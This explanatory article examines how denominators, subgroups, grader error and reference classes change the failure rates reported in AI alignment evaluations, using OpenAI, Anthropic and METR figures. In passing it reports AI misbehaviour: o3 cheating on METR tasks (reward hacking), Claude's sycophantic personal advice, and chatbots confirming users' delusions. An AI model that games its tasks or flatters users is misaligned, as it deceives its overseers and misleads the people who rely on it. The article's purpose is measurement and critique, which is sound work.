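# How the choice of reference population changes conclusions in AI alignment evaluations

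## Rates, denominators and reference populations

An alignment evaluation tests how closely an AI system's behavior matches what its developers and users intend. An evaluator may send a chatbot several thousand prompts and count the harmful replies, or sample real conversations and count those in which the chatbot told its user only what the user wanted to hear. The published result is usually a rate, the share of cases in which the system misbehaved, and it depends on the choice of cases as well as on the system.

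Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude, the company's chatbot, what to do in their personal lives. Of these conversations, the rate was 25% in those about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Depending on which rate a reader saw, the behaviour could seem fairly rare or routine.

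*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes a rate as the number of observed harms or failures (the numerator) divided by the number of opportunities for them to occur (the denominator). A regulator can learn little from the numerator alone. If reports of AI harm double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, or people may be detecting more harms, reporting more of them, or using AI twice as much.

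The unit of count is what counts as one case, such as a user, a message, a conversation, an attempt or a run. The reference population is the set of cases that the evaluator wants the rate to describe, which is often larger than the set examined. A test with 1,000 prompts has a denominator of 1,000, but people usually want its rate to describe the requests that users will send next month. How well the test prompts represent those requests depends on how the evaluator picked them.

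### Units, cases and weights

Anyone who computes a rate must decide what to count, which cases to include and how much weight to give each one. Changing any of these decisions can change the rate even if the system's behaviour stays the same.

Santoro illustrates the choice of unit with hospitals, where AI systems contribute to diagnosis and treatment. An evaluator could divide adverse outcomes by the number of model outputs, including the many risk scores that no clinician looks at, by the number of decisions in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation, or by the number of patient encounters in which any AI system was active. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 such encounters, each with 300 model outputs and 5 AI-assisted decisions, harm to 10 patients would give a rate of 1% per encounter, 0.2% per decision and about 0.003% per output. Santoro adds that each choice implies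 a different view of where responsibility lies, and that even a well-measured rate per decision would not establish that AI caused the harm. Establishing causation would require a comparison with unassisted care.

The rate per conversation also depends on how failures cluster. If 1,000 conversations of ten messages each contain ten bad messages in total, the rate per message is 0.1%. The rate per conversation is 0.1% if all ten are in the same conversation and 1% if each is in a different one. A count by message therefore does not determine a count by conversation or by person, which is one reason OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT users in crisis need careful reading.

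The choice of which cases to count is easier to overlook. Anthropic began with a random sample of 1 million conversations and filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. It then used a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to find the roughly 38,000 in which someone wanted personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those, or about 3,400 conversations, which is about 0.5% of all 639,000. The smaller figure is a valid measure of how often a conversation with Claude contains sycophantic personal advice, but it leaves out any sycophancy in the other 600,000 conversations.

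Test designers face a similar choice when they select tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the independent evaluation group METR, reports how often OpenAI's o3 model cheated on METR's programming and research tasks. An early version of the model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one suite of tasks. On another suite, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and on one task in that suite the model eventually cheated in every run. The pooled rate could fall almost anywhere between the two suites' rates, depending on how many runs come from each.

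Many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give every question equal weight, so topics with more questions count for more in the average score. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) gives the example of a biology benchmark dominated by one branch of the subject. A model that does well only in that branch gets a score that makes it look competent in biology as a whole. When the researchers removed some questions from overrepresented topics in existing benchmarks, average accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering test, often shifted by a statistically significant amount, while scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed comparatively stable.

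The weight given to each category of questions can change how models rank as well as what they score. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, across subject categories, and found that 29.5% of model pairs ranked in one order on science and in the opposite order on art and sports. The two models in such a pair tie at some mix of the two categories, so a benchmark designer who chooses the mix also determines which model scores higher, perhaps without realizing it.

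### How an overall rate can hide a failing subgroup

A subgroup is any part of the reference population, such as the speakers of one language or the users of one age. If the subgroups do not overlap and together cover the whole population, the overall rate is a weighted average of their rates:

overall rate = (share of subgroup 1 × its rate) + (share of subgroup 2 × its rate) + …

Suppose that 95% of a chatbot's traffic fails at a rate of 0.5% and the remaining 5% fails at a rate of 10.5%. The overall failure rate is (0.95 × 0.5%) + (0.05 × 10.5%) = 0.475% + 0.525% = 1%, which is twice the rate in the larger group and less than a tenth of the rate in the smaller one. The smaller group produces more than half of the failures. If it grew to half of the traffic, the overall rate would rise to 5.5% without any change in the model.

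A reader who has only the overall rate can still work out how bad things might be for a subgroup. No term in the sum can be negative, so a subgroup's share times its rate cannot exceed the overall rate. Dividing by the share gives an upper bound:

rate in the subgroup ≤ overall rate ÷ subgroup's share

If the overall failure rate is 1% and a subgroup accounts for 5% of the traffic, the subgroup's failure rate could be as high as 20%, which would happen if nobody else saw any failures. This maximum rises as the subgroup shrinks. A subgroup with 1% of the traffic could see failures every time while the overall rate stayed at 1%.

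Anthropic's figures allow the same calculation on real conversations. Relationships accounted for 12% of the guidance conversations, and 25% of those were sycophantic, which contributes 3 percentage points of the overall 9% rate. About an eighth of the conversations thus produced a third of the sycophantic ones, and the rate across all other domains was just under 7%. Anthropic also reports that relationships had more sycophantic conversations than any other domain. Spirituality, with a sycophancy rate of 38%, must therefore have contributed less than 3 points, so it made up less than about 8% of guidance conversations. Anthropic concentrated its training on relationships, where the number of sycophantic conversations was highest. Someone concerned about the individual who asks Claude about spiritual matters would have had reason to start with spirituality, because the rate there was higher.

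The formula can also be used to check published numbers. Anthropic reports a sycophancy rate of 18% when users push back against Claude's answers and 9% when they do not. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and in an average of 15% across other domains. These figures imply an overall rate of about 10.4%, somewhat above the published 9%. Rounding explains only part of the difference. The rest may come from averaging across domains without weighting them by size.

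### Simpson's paradox

Comparing two overall rates brings a further difficulty, because each may rest on a different mixture. Suppose that model A and model B have each answered 1,000 prompts, some easy and some hard, with these failures:

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 of 100 (1%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 181 of 1,000 (18.1%) |
| Model B | 18 of 900 (2%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |

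Model B fails more often than model A on both easy and hard prompts, yet A's overall failure rate is nearly four times B's. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling subgroups reverses a comparison that holds within each of them. Here, 90% of A's prompts were hard and 90% of B's were easy, so A's overall rate is close to its rate on hard prompts and B's is close to its rate on easy ones. If both models had A's mix of prompts, A would fail 18.1% of the time and B 27.2%; with B's mix, the rates would be 2.9% and 4.8%. Model A has the lower overall failure rate under any shared mix, because averaging with the same weights preserves an order that holds in every subgroup.

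Running both models on the same fixed set of prompts therefore rules out the paradox. It can occur when evaluators compare models on the traffic each one receives, for instance if customers send their hardest work to the model they trust most. It can also occur in a fixed test when crashed runs are left out of the count, if one model loses mainly hard tasks and the other mainly easy ones.

However, splitting the data is not always the right remedy. Suppose the "hard" cases are conversations that have turned long and hostile, and model A's early replies made them so. Comparing the models separately on hostile and calm conversations would leave out part of the harm A caused. If both models started with similar users, the pooled rate would be the fairer comparison. The choice depends on whether the difference in the mix of cases existed before the models acted or was caused by them.

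Pooling can also hide a difference without reversing it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. It found no such spillover across all contexts combined, but in ambiguous contexts, where the text leaves the answer open, the models became significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, although it is more masking than reversal.

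### Grader error when failures are rare

All of this arithmetic takes for granted that the evaluator knows which responses were failures. In practice a grader has to decide, and for large samples the grader is often another AI model. Two numbers describe its accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. The evaluator then observes

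observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

which is the mixture formula again, with real failures and acceptable responses as the two subgroups.

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 responses, a million responses contain 100 failures. A grader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%, which most evaluators would consider good, flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 acceptable responses. The observed rate is therefore about 0.109%, or 11 times the true rate, and only 90 of the 1,090 flags, about 8%, are correct. If the developer then halved the true rate, the observed rate would fall only to 0.104%, and the evaluator could easily miss the improvement.

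The same grader performs well where failures are common. In a subgroup with a true failure rate of 10%, the observed rate would be about 9.1%, and 99% of the grader's flags would be correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that imperfect graders generally overstate low failure rates and understate high ones. The observed and true rates are equal when the true rate is FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR), or about 1% for this grader. Grader error therefore narrows the apparent gap between a safe majority and a failing subgroup. A true thousandfold difference, between 0.01% and 10%, would appear to be about 83-fold.

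An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for AI graders. Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample that humans have also labelled, and widen the confidence interval to account for uncertainty in those estimates. In one of their examples, the grader wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. An interval narrower than 10 percentage points then requires about 200 human labels, even with an unlimited supply of test cases.

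Rare failures require far more human-checked responses. Suppose the evaluator in the one-in-10,000 example estimates the FPR from 10,000 acceptable responses that humans have checked. The grader should wrongly flag about 10 of them, but chance could easily produce 5 or 15. Five flags would give a corrected failure rate of about 0.07%, more than six times the true rate, and 15 would give a negative rate. A weak grader makes these errors larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that when the TPR and FPR are close, the correction divides by a number near zero, so small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result.

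Negative corrected rates appear in published work. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI grader to check whether items recommended by language models existed in a shop's or website's catalogue. For MovieLens, a film dataset, the calibration set had only three labelled items from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main result, which seems sensible. The grader's error rate was 2.3% on MovieLens, 7.5% on Yelp and 21.8% on Amazon. A single pooled error rate would have given the wrong correction for at least some of the catalogues, so an evaluator who wants corrected rates for subgroups may need human labels from each subgroup.

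### When a test finds no failures

Many safety tests find no failures, but this does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

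After 10,000 cases with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If 100 of those cases came from users under 18, the bound for that subgroup is 3%. The mixture formula gives the same result, since dividing the overall bound of 0.03% by the subgroup's 1% share also gives 3%. To show that the 0.03% bound, which seems to cover everyone, holds for these users, the evaluator would need about 10,000 clean cases from the subgroup. Those cases would also have to be independent draws from the subgroup, because a hundred rewordings of one prompt provide much less information than a hundred different prompts.

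The rule also assumes that the grader would have caught any failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that AI graders caught only about a fifth of defect patterns when monitoring agents that handle customers' transactions over several turns of conversation. A known TPR of 20% raises the bound from 3/*n* to 15/*n*, because five failures occur for every one that the grader flags. If nobody has measured the TPR, no bound follows, and the paper likewise concludes that a flagged rate of 0% cannot limit the true rate without independent human labels. For a flagged rate of 10%, it calculates illustrative true rates of 29% to 56%. These figures indicate only a rough order of magnitude, because the calculation combines a TPR per defect pattern with a flagged rate per turn of conversation.

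### The reference class problem

The difficulty of choosing a population long predates AI, and philosophers call it the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, the frequency of an event differs from class to class, and the data do not determine which frequency is the probability for that case.

The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in the nineteenth century. One of his examples was an Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis) who is considering a stay in Madeira. Suppose that nine in ten English people suffer from living there and that nine in ten consumptives benefit. Both statistics can be true and both apply to the man, but they support opposite advice. Even together, they don't determine the rate for consumptive English people, nearly all of whom might recover or nearly all of whom might die. Venn's remedy was to collect separate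 figures for the narrower group, but he recognised that each added detail leaves fewer people to count, and that a sufficiently detailed description fits only the man himself.

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, later proposed a rule for this trade-off, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Under the rule of three, moving from all users to a subgroup of 1% makes the class a better match for the person in question but the bound a hundred times looser. Reichenbach's rule also doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. An evaluator who has one failure rate for teenagers and another for Portuguese speakers, but none for Portuguese-speaking teenagers, faces the same problem as in the example of the man bound for Madeira.

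Venn and Reichenbach identified probability with frequency in a long series of cases, and philosophers have usually regarded the reference class problem as a weakness of that view. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that rival views also face it. If probability measures a physical tendency, one must still specify the set-up that has the tendency. If it measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, one must specify the evidence. Some accounts do avoid the problem. On a purely subjective account, for example, a probability is a person's degree of belief and need only cohere with that person's other degrees of belief. Hájek replies that such accounts avoid the problem by being uninformative, since they leave unclear why anyone should let probability guide a decision.

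Hájek himself proposes treating probability as conditional from the start. "The probability that this man will recover" is then incomplete until somebody adds "given that he is English" or "given that he is consumptive". This removes the puzzle about which figure is the man's one true probability, but he still has to decide whether to sail, and Hájek concedes that the problem of which condition to act on remains.

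An AI system's failure rate depends on the population over which it is measured, and the population that suits one decision may be wrong for another. A company that wants to know how many people its chatbot harmed last month needs production traffic, the real conversations people have with a released model, in the proportions in which they occurred. A school deciding whether to let its pupils use the chatbot needs the rate among children of their age, even if they produce only a thousandth of the traffic. An engineer checking whether a new version improves on the old one needs to test both on the same prompts, and may deliberately choose prompts that the old version handled badly, because a random sample would contain too few failures to compare. The engineer's rate will probably be much higher than the company's, and the school can't use either in place of the rate among children.

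## How many ChatGPT users are in crisis, by person, message and test case

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. It covers three areas: psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each area, it gives a share of weekly users, a share of messages and a score on a set of difficult test conversations.

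The company published shares but no counts. Its chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* (2025) reported that they sent about 18 billion messages. Those totals give the following counts:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages | Messages a week |
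|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit planning or intent) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit ideation or intent) | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

Gizmodo added up the three groups of users and got nearly three million people. But OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one kind of risk, so the sum counts them more than once. The number of different people could be between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and just under 3 million.

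### Why the share of users is larger than the share of messages

A user counts towards the weekly figure after showing signs at any point in the week, even if nearly all of that person's other messages are about homework or recipes. The average user sends 22.5 messages a week (18 billion ÷ 800 million). The 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania sent about 3.2 flagged messages each. Dividing the first number by the second gives 7, which is also the ratio of 0.07% to 0.01%. In general,

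user share ÷ message share = messages per average user ÷ flagged messages per flagged user

so the user share is larger whenever flagged users send fewer flagged messages than the average user sends in total. For emotional attachment the ratio is 5, or 4.5 flagged messages per flagged user. These are rough numbers, because a published 0.01% could be anything between 0.005% and 0.015%. With rounding, the 3.2 messages could be as few as 1.5 or as many as 5.

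The same calculation doesn't work for the suicide figures because the two shares cover different things. The user share counts people whose conversations include explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the message share also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing 9 million messages by 1.2 million people would give 7.5 messages each, but some of those messages probably came from people outside the 1.2 million. Gizmodo combined the two figures, saying that users with explicit signs accounted for 0.05% of messages.

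OpenAI did not publish the number of people who showed any sign of suicidal thoughts, explicit or implicit. If each of them sent at least one flagged message, there were at most 9 million, or about 1.1% of weekly users. The lower limit is presumably the 1.2 million people with explicit signs, the group reported in the headlines. The full group could therefore be anywhere from about the same size as that one to more than seven times as large.

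### Errors in detecting rare signs

OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can significantly change the reported numbers. It describes a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, and recall, or the true positive rate. To catch a useful share of the real cases, OpenAI has to accept some false alarms. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. OpenAI gives no figure for precision or recall, so readers cannot apply the correction for grader error.

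False alarms may distort the user figure more than the message figure, because every message a person sends is another chance for them to be wrongly flagged. If the detector wrongly flagged 3 in every 100,000 ordinary messages, it would produce 540,000 false flags a week. If each fell on a different person, they would account for nearly all of the 560,000 people with supposed signs of psychosis or mania, but less than a third of the flagged messages. OpenAI may well require more than one flagged message before it counts a user, which would reduce the distortion. Missed cases would lower both figures.

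Even a classifier that perfectly detected written signs of crisis would not measure how many people are in crisis. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, a group that includes several psychiatrists, argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two users may write similar things in very different states, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. The group proposes that clinicians report suspected chatbot-related episodes and that consenting patients donate their transcripts, which researchers could link to hospital admissions and other health records. This would take much longer than running a classifier over a week of messages, but it would measure what happened to people.

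### "Extremely rare" and more than a million people

OpenAI describes conversations that raise these concerns as "extremely rare". Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* (2025) led with the millions of people a week whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Both descriptions fit the data. An engineer deciding how much traffic needs special handling could reasonably start with the share, which is 0.15%, or about one user in 670, but a crisis service needs the count. If 200 million more people began using ChatGPT and none were suicidal, the share would fall from 0.15% to 0.12%, but 1.2 million people would still need help.

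A third denominator is the group of people most susceptible to the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written of serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals interviewed by the *New York Times* thought that OpenAI might be understating the risk. Slashdot's excerpt, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, reports that they pointed to people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. If ChatGPT's users resemble that population and all 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania belong to this group, about 0.5% to 1.4% of the group show those signs each week, compared with 0.07% of all users.

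These shares include people who were already in distress when they opened the app and people the conversation helped, so they don't measure harm done by ChatGPT. Assessing the model would require knowing how often it responded badly to these users.

Some readers compared the figures with rates of mental illness in the general population. In a forum discussion of the article *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs*, one commenter noted that 2.8% of Americans have bipolar disorder in a given year and concluded that OpenAI's estimate was not notably high. But the 2.8% includes everyone who has the disorder during a year, and most of them are not in a manic episode in any particular week.

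The same mismatch affects comparisons for suicide. US government surveys find that about 5% of adults seriously consider suicide each year, and that between 1% and 2% make a plan. Suppose 1.5% make a plan. If each person's planning fell within a single week, about 0.03% of adults would be planning suicide in any given week (1.5% ÷ 52). If it lasted all year, the weekly share would be 1.5%. OpenAI's 0.15% is five times the first number and a tenth of the second, so the comparison cannot show whether ChatGPT's users are at higher or lower risk than other people. The surveys also ask every respondent about suicide, while OpenAI can count only users who bring it up with ChatGPT. And OpenAI's users include teenagers and people outside the United States, whom the surveys of US adults don't cover.

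Multiplying the weekly figure of 1.2 million by 52 would not give a reliable yearly total, because the same people may appear in more than one week.

Repeated estimates would at least show whether the problem was growing. Steven Adler, who led safety-related research and products at OpenAI until late 2024, has called for AI companies to disclose more about their users' mental health. He has also warned that companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them, as Raicu recounts in *About Chatbot Psychosis* (2025). Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, points out that the subtitle of OpenAI's post announces a 65% to 80% reduction in poor responses. OpenAI chose which numbers to release and when, although it did publish some uncomfortable ones, and the numbers may still be accurate.

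OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and described new tests that simulate long conversations, but it gave no new estimate of how many users are in crisis. If the October shares still held, 630,000 people a week would show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

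These figures may not hold. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time and that its users have become more diverse. If people send more messages each week, the share of users with at least one flagged message will tend to rise even if the share of messages that are flagged stays the same. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in October 2026 that fewer than 2% of teenage users interact with the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. Long sessions may be a warning sign, but time spent is a poor measure of the share of teenagers in crisis.

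### Scores on test conversations and the missing failure rate

OpenAI's third population is a set of test conversations, more than 1,000 in each area, that it chose because they were likely to draw out undesired responses. An automated grader judged whether the new version of GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, responded as OpenAI wanted. On mental health, 92% of its responses were compliant, compared with 27% for the previous version. On suicide and self-harm the rates were 91% and 77%, and on emotional reliance they were 97% and 50%.

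OpenAI also estimated improvements in production traffic, and asked clinicians to compare the new model's responses with those of GPT-4o, an older model. The table restates the test scores as failure rates to put them on the same footing:

| Area | Failures on hard tests, previous and new GPT-5 | Reduction on hard tests | Reduction in production | Reduction found by clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
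| Mental health | 73% and 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% and 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% and 3% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The improvement for mental health is much larger than for suicide and self-harm on the hard tests, the same in production, and smaller according to the clinicians. The clinicians' comparison has a different starting point, so its different result is not surprising. But the hard-test and production comparisons both start from GPT-5 before the update, and they still rank the areas differently.

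The production column lacks a starting failure rate. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. If ChatGPT sent one reply to each of the 1.8 million weekly messages with signs of psychosis or mania, the first case would leave 126,000 poor replies a week and the second 12,600. Without the starting rate, a reader cannot compute how many poor replies remain, how many the update prevented, or how many people received one. OpenAI states that error rates on its tests do not represent average traffic, so a reader cannot use the 8% failure rate from those tests instead.

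The production estimates also differ in what they cover. The mental health estimate covers "challenging conversations" in production traffic, and OpenAI does not say what share of the flagged messages appear in those conversations. The suicide and self-harm estimate reflects additional safeguards as well as the new model, so readers cannot tell how much of that improvement came from retraining GPT-5.

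Clinicians also disagree about what counts as a poor response. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If half of the responses were undesirable, two clinicians judging at random in those proportions would agree 50% of the time, and the observed agreement would be a moderate improvement. If only a fifth were undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the observed agreement would be little better. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair", which seems right.

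Disagreement among clinicians also limits how high a model can score with them. When two clinicians disagree about a response, one of their two verdicts is unfavourable, so a disagreement rate of 23% to 29% means that at least 11.5% to 14.5% of verdicts were unfavourable. The average approval rate for those responses therefore cannot have exceeded about 88%. This does not contradict the automated score of 92%, because the clinicians also reviewed responses from older models. But it suggests that the automated grader's verdicts are more consistent than those of the experts whose judgment it is meant to reflect.

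Test results also depend on whether failures are counted per response or per conversation. OpenAI estimates that its latest models kept "over 95% reliability" in difficult long conversations. If 95% is the rate for single responses and failures are independent, a conversation with 40 responses has an 87% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), though failures probably cluster, which would make the chance much lower. If 95% is the rate for whole conversations, the chance is 5%. Morrin and colleagues argue that evaluators should assess whole conversations and report how the model's behaviour changes from turn to turn, since harmful conversations often last hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. They cite a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after sending ChatGPT more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts.

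### The same advice for people in different circumstances

All of these measurements depend on what users write, but a user may also be at risk because of something they leave out. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event and receive identical advice about eating fewer calories than they burn. The advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

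The researchers tested this with questions about health and personal finance, based on Reddit posts. They wrote six questions for each of four themes per domain, worded so that anyone could have asked them. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented profiles of users with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several compounding problems, such as low income, isolation and chronic illness. The researchers selected three profiles per level for each theme.

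Three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered the questions without seeing a profile. A fourth, OpenAI's o3, graded the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for the user in a given profile. The ranges below show the lowest and highest average scores among the three models:

| Grader's information | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
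| No profile | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| Low-vulnerability profile | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| Medium-vulnerability profile | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| High-vulnerability profile | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The answers were the same in every row, so the two-point drop for highly vulnerable users came entirely from the change in user. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with GPT-5 scoring highest or joint highest in every row and Claude Sonnet 4 lowest. The user profiles would therefore have been much more useful to a company deciding whether to offer any of the three models to vulnerable people than to one choosing between them.

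An average over all users could still look reassuring. If 70% of people asking for health advice had low vulnerability, 20% medium and 10% high, the average score would be about 4.8, close to the roughly 5.1 that the grader gave without a profile. The study does not estimate the real proportions, and its profiles are not a representative sample of users.

People often tell a chatbot about themselves, which might allow it to adapt its advice. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. To choose the facts, they asked professionals which mattered most for safety and regular chatbot users which they would be most likely to mention. The two lists overlapped heavily, and using one or the other made no significant difference. With more facts in the question, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4,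 but remained about a point below the scores from a grader without the profile.

The main weakness is the grader, o3, whose scores the researchers did not check against those of human experts. Given details of a user's debts and illnesses, a model may lower an answer's score more than a doctor or financial adviser would. The researchers are confident about the direction of the effect, which was the same for all three models in both domains, but cautious about its size. That seems fair for an exploratory study. The anorexia example also shows a limit of OpenAI's estimates, since nothing in the 17-year-old's question would lead a classifier to flag it.

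### Anthropic's count by conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, measures a related problem by conversation. The researchers examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead to actions that conflict with the user's values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

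The most common severe problem was distortion of beliefs, such as Claude confirming a user's delusion. The researchers found it in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the study puts severe distortion of value judgments at about 1 in 2,100 conversations and severe distortion of actions at about 1 in 6,000. Milder forms of each appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

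Anthropic's 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is a share of people, based on what they wrote, while Anthropic's is a share of conversations, based on how Claude responded. A user whose delusions the chatbot gently contradicted would count only in OpenAI's figure. Anthropic's closest counterpart to OpenAI's figures is its rate of severe user vulnerability, which includes acute crises and was about 1 in 300 conversations. That rate also counts conversations rather than people, and it covers a broader range of distress.

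The rate also depends on which conversations are included. Software development accounted for about 40% of the conversations and carried almost no risk of this kind. If it contributed no severe cases, the rate of severe belief distortion in the remaining 60% would be about 0.13%, or 1 in 800. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems. That figure includes moderate cases, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.076%.

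Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human labels, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of the human rating. That agreement is limited support for the severe rates, because a moderate case rated as severe still counts as within one level. Moderate belief distortion occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations, roughly five times as often as severe distortion. If the classifier rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the published severe rate. The screening step lowers the rate instead, since it discarded slightly more than 10% of conversations with moderate or severe signs.

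The study also found evidence in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018% that users had regretted following Claude's advice. The researchers think these are probably lower bounds, because people who regret a message that Claude drafted may never return to say so.

None of these rates shows how many people were affected, because the severe cases may be spread across many users or concentrated in a few. Some concentration is likely, since Anthropic observes that the pattern most often involves people who repeatedly seek Claude's guidance on emotionally charged decisions. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not tell whether two conversations came from the same person.

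## How often models misbehave on hard test prompts and in ordinary use

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on crisis conversations chosen to be difficult. Developers also choose difficult prompts to test for many other kinds of misbehaviour, so the published failure rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter failures. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method for estimating the failure rate in ordinary use before it releases a model, and published enough data to compare that rate with the one on difficult prompts.

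### Why developers choose hard prompts

A test stops being informative once every new model passes it. OpenAI's earlier tests had nearly reached this point, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model. OpenAI therefore built a new set from "challenging prompts", drawn from real conversations of a kind that its existing models did not yet handle well. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on such prompts and warns, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

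Comparing two models also takes far fewer replies with hard prompts. Suppose a new model produces hateful content 50% more often than the old one. If the rates in ordinary traffic are 10 and 15 per 100,000 replies, an evaluator needs nearly 800,000 replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If hard prompts raise the rates to 10% and 15%, about 700 replies from each model are enough.

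The drawback is that rates on hard prompts have no fixed relation to rates in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give both for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026:

| Prohibited content | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in production | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
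| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | none |

Graphic violence was two and a half times as common as sexual content on the hard prompts but only an eighth as common in production, so no single factor can convert hard-prompt rates into production rates. For extremist content, four successive models had no failures on the hard prompts, while the production rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

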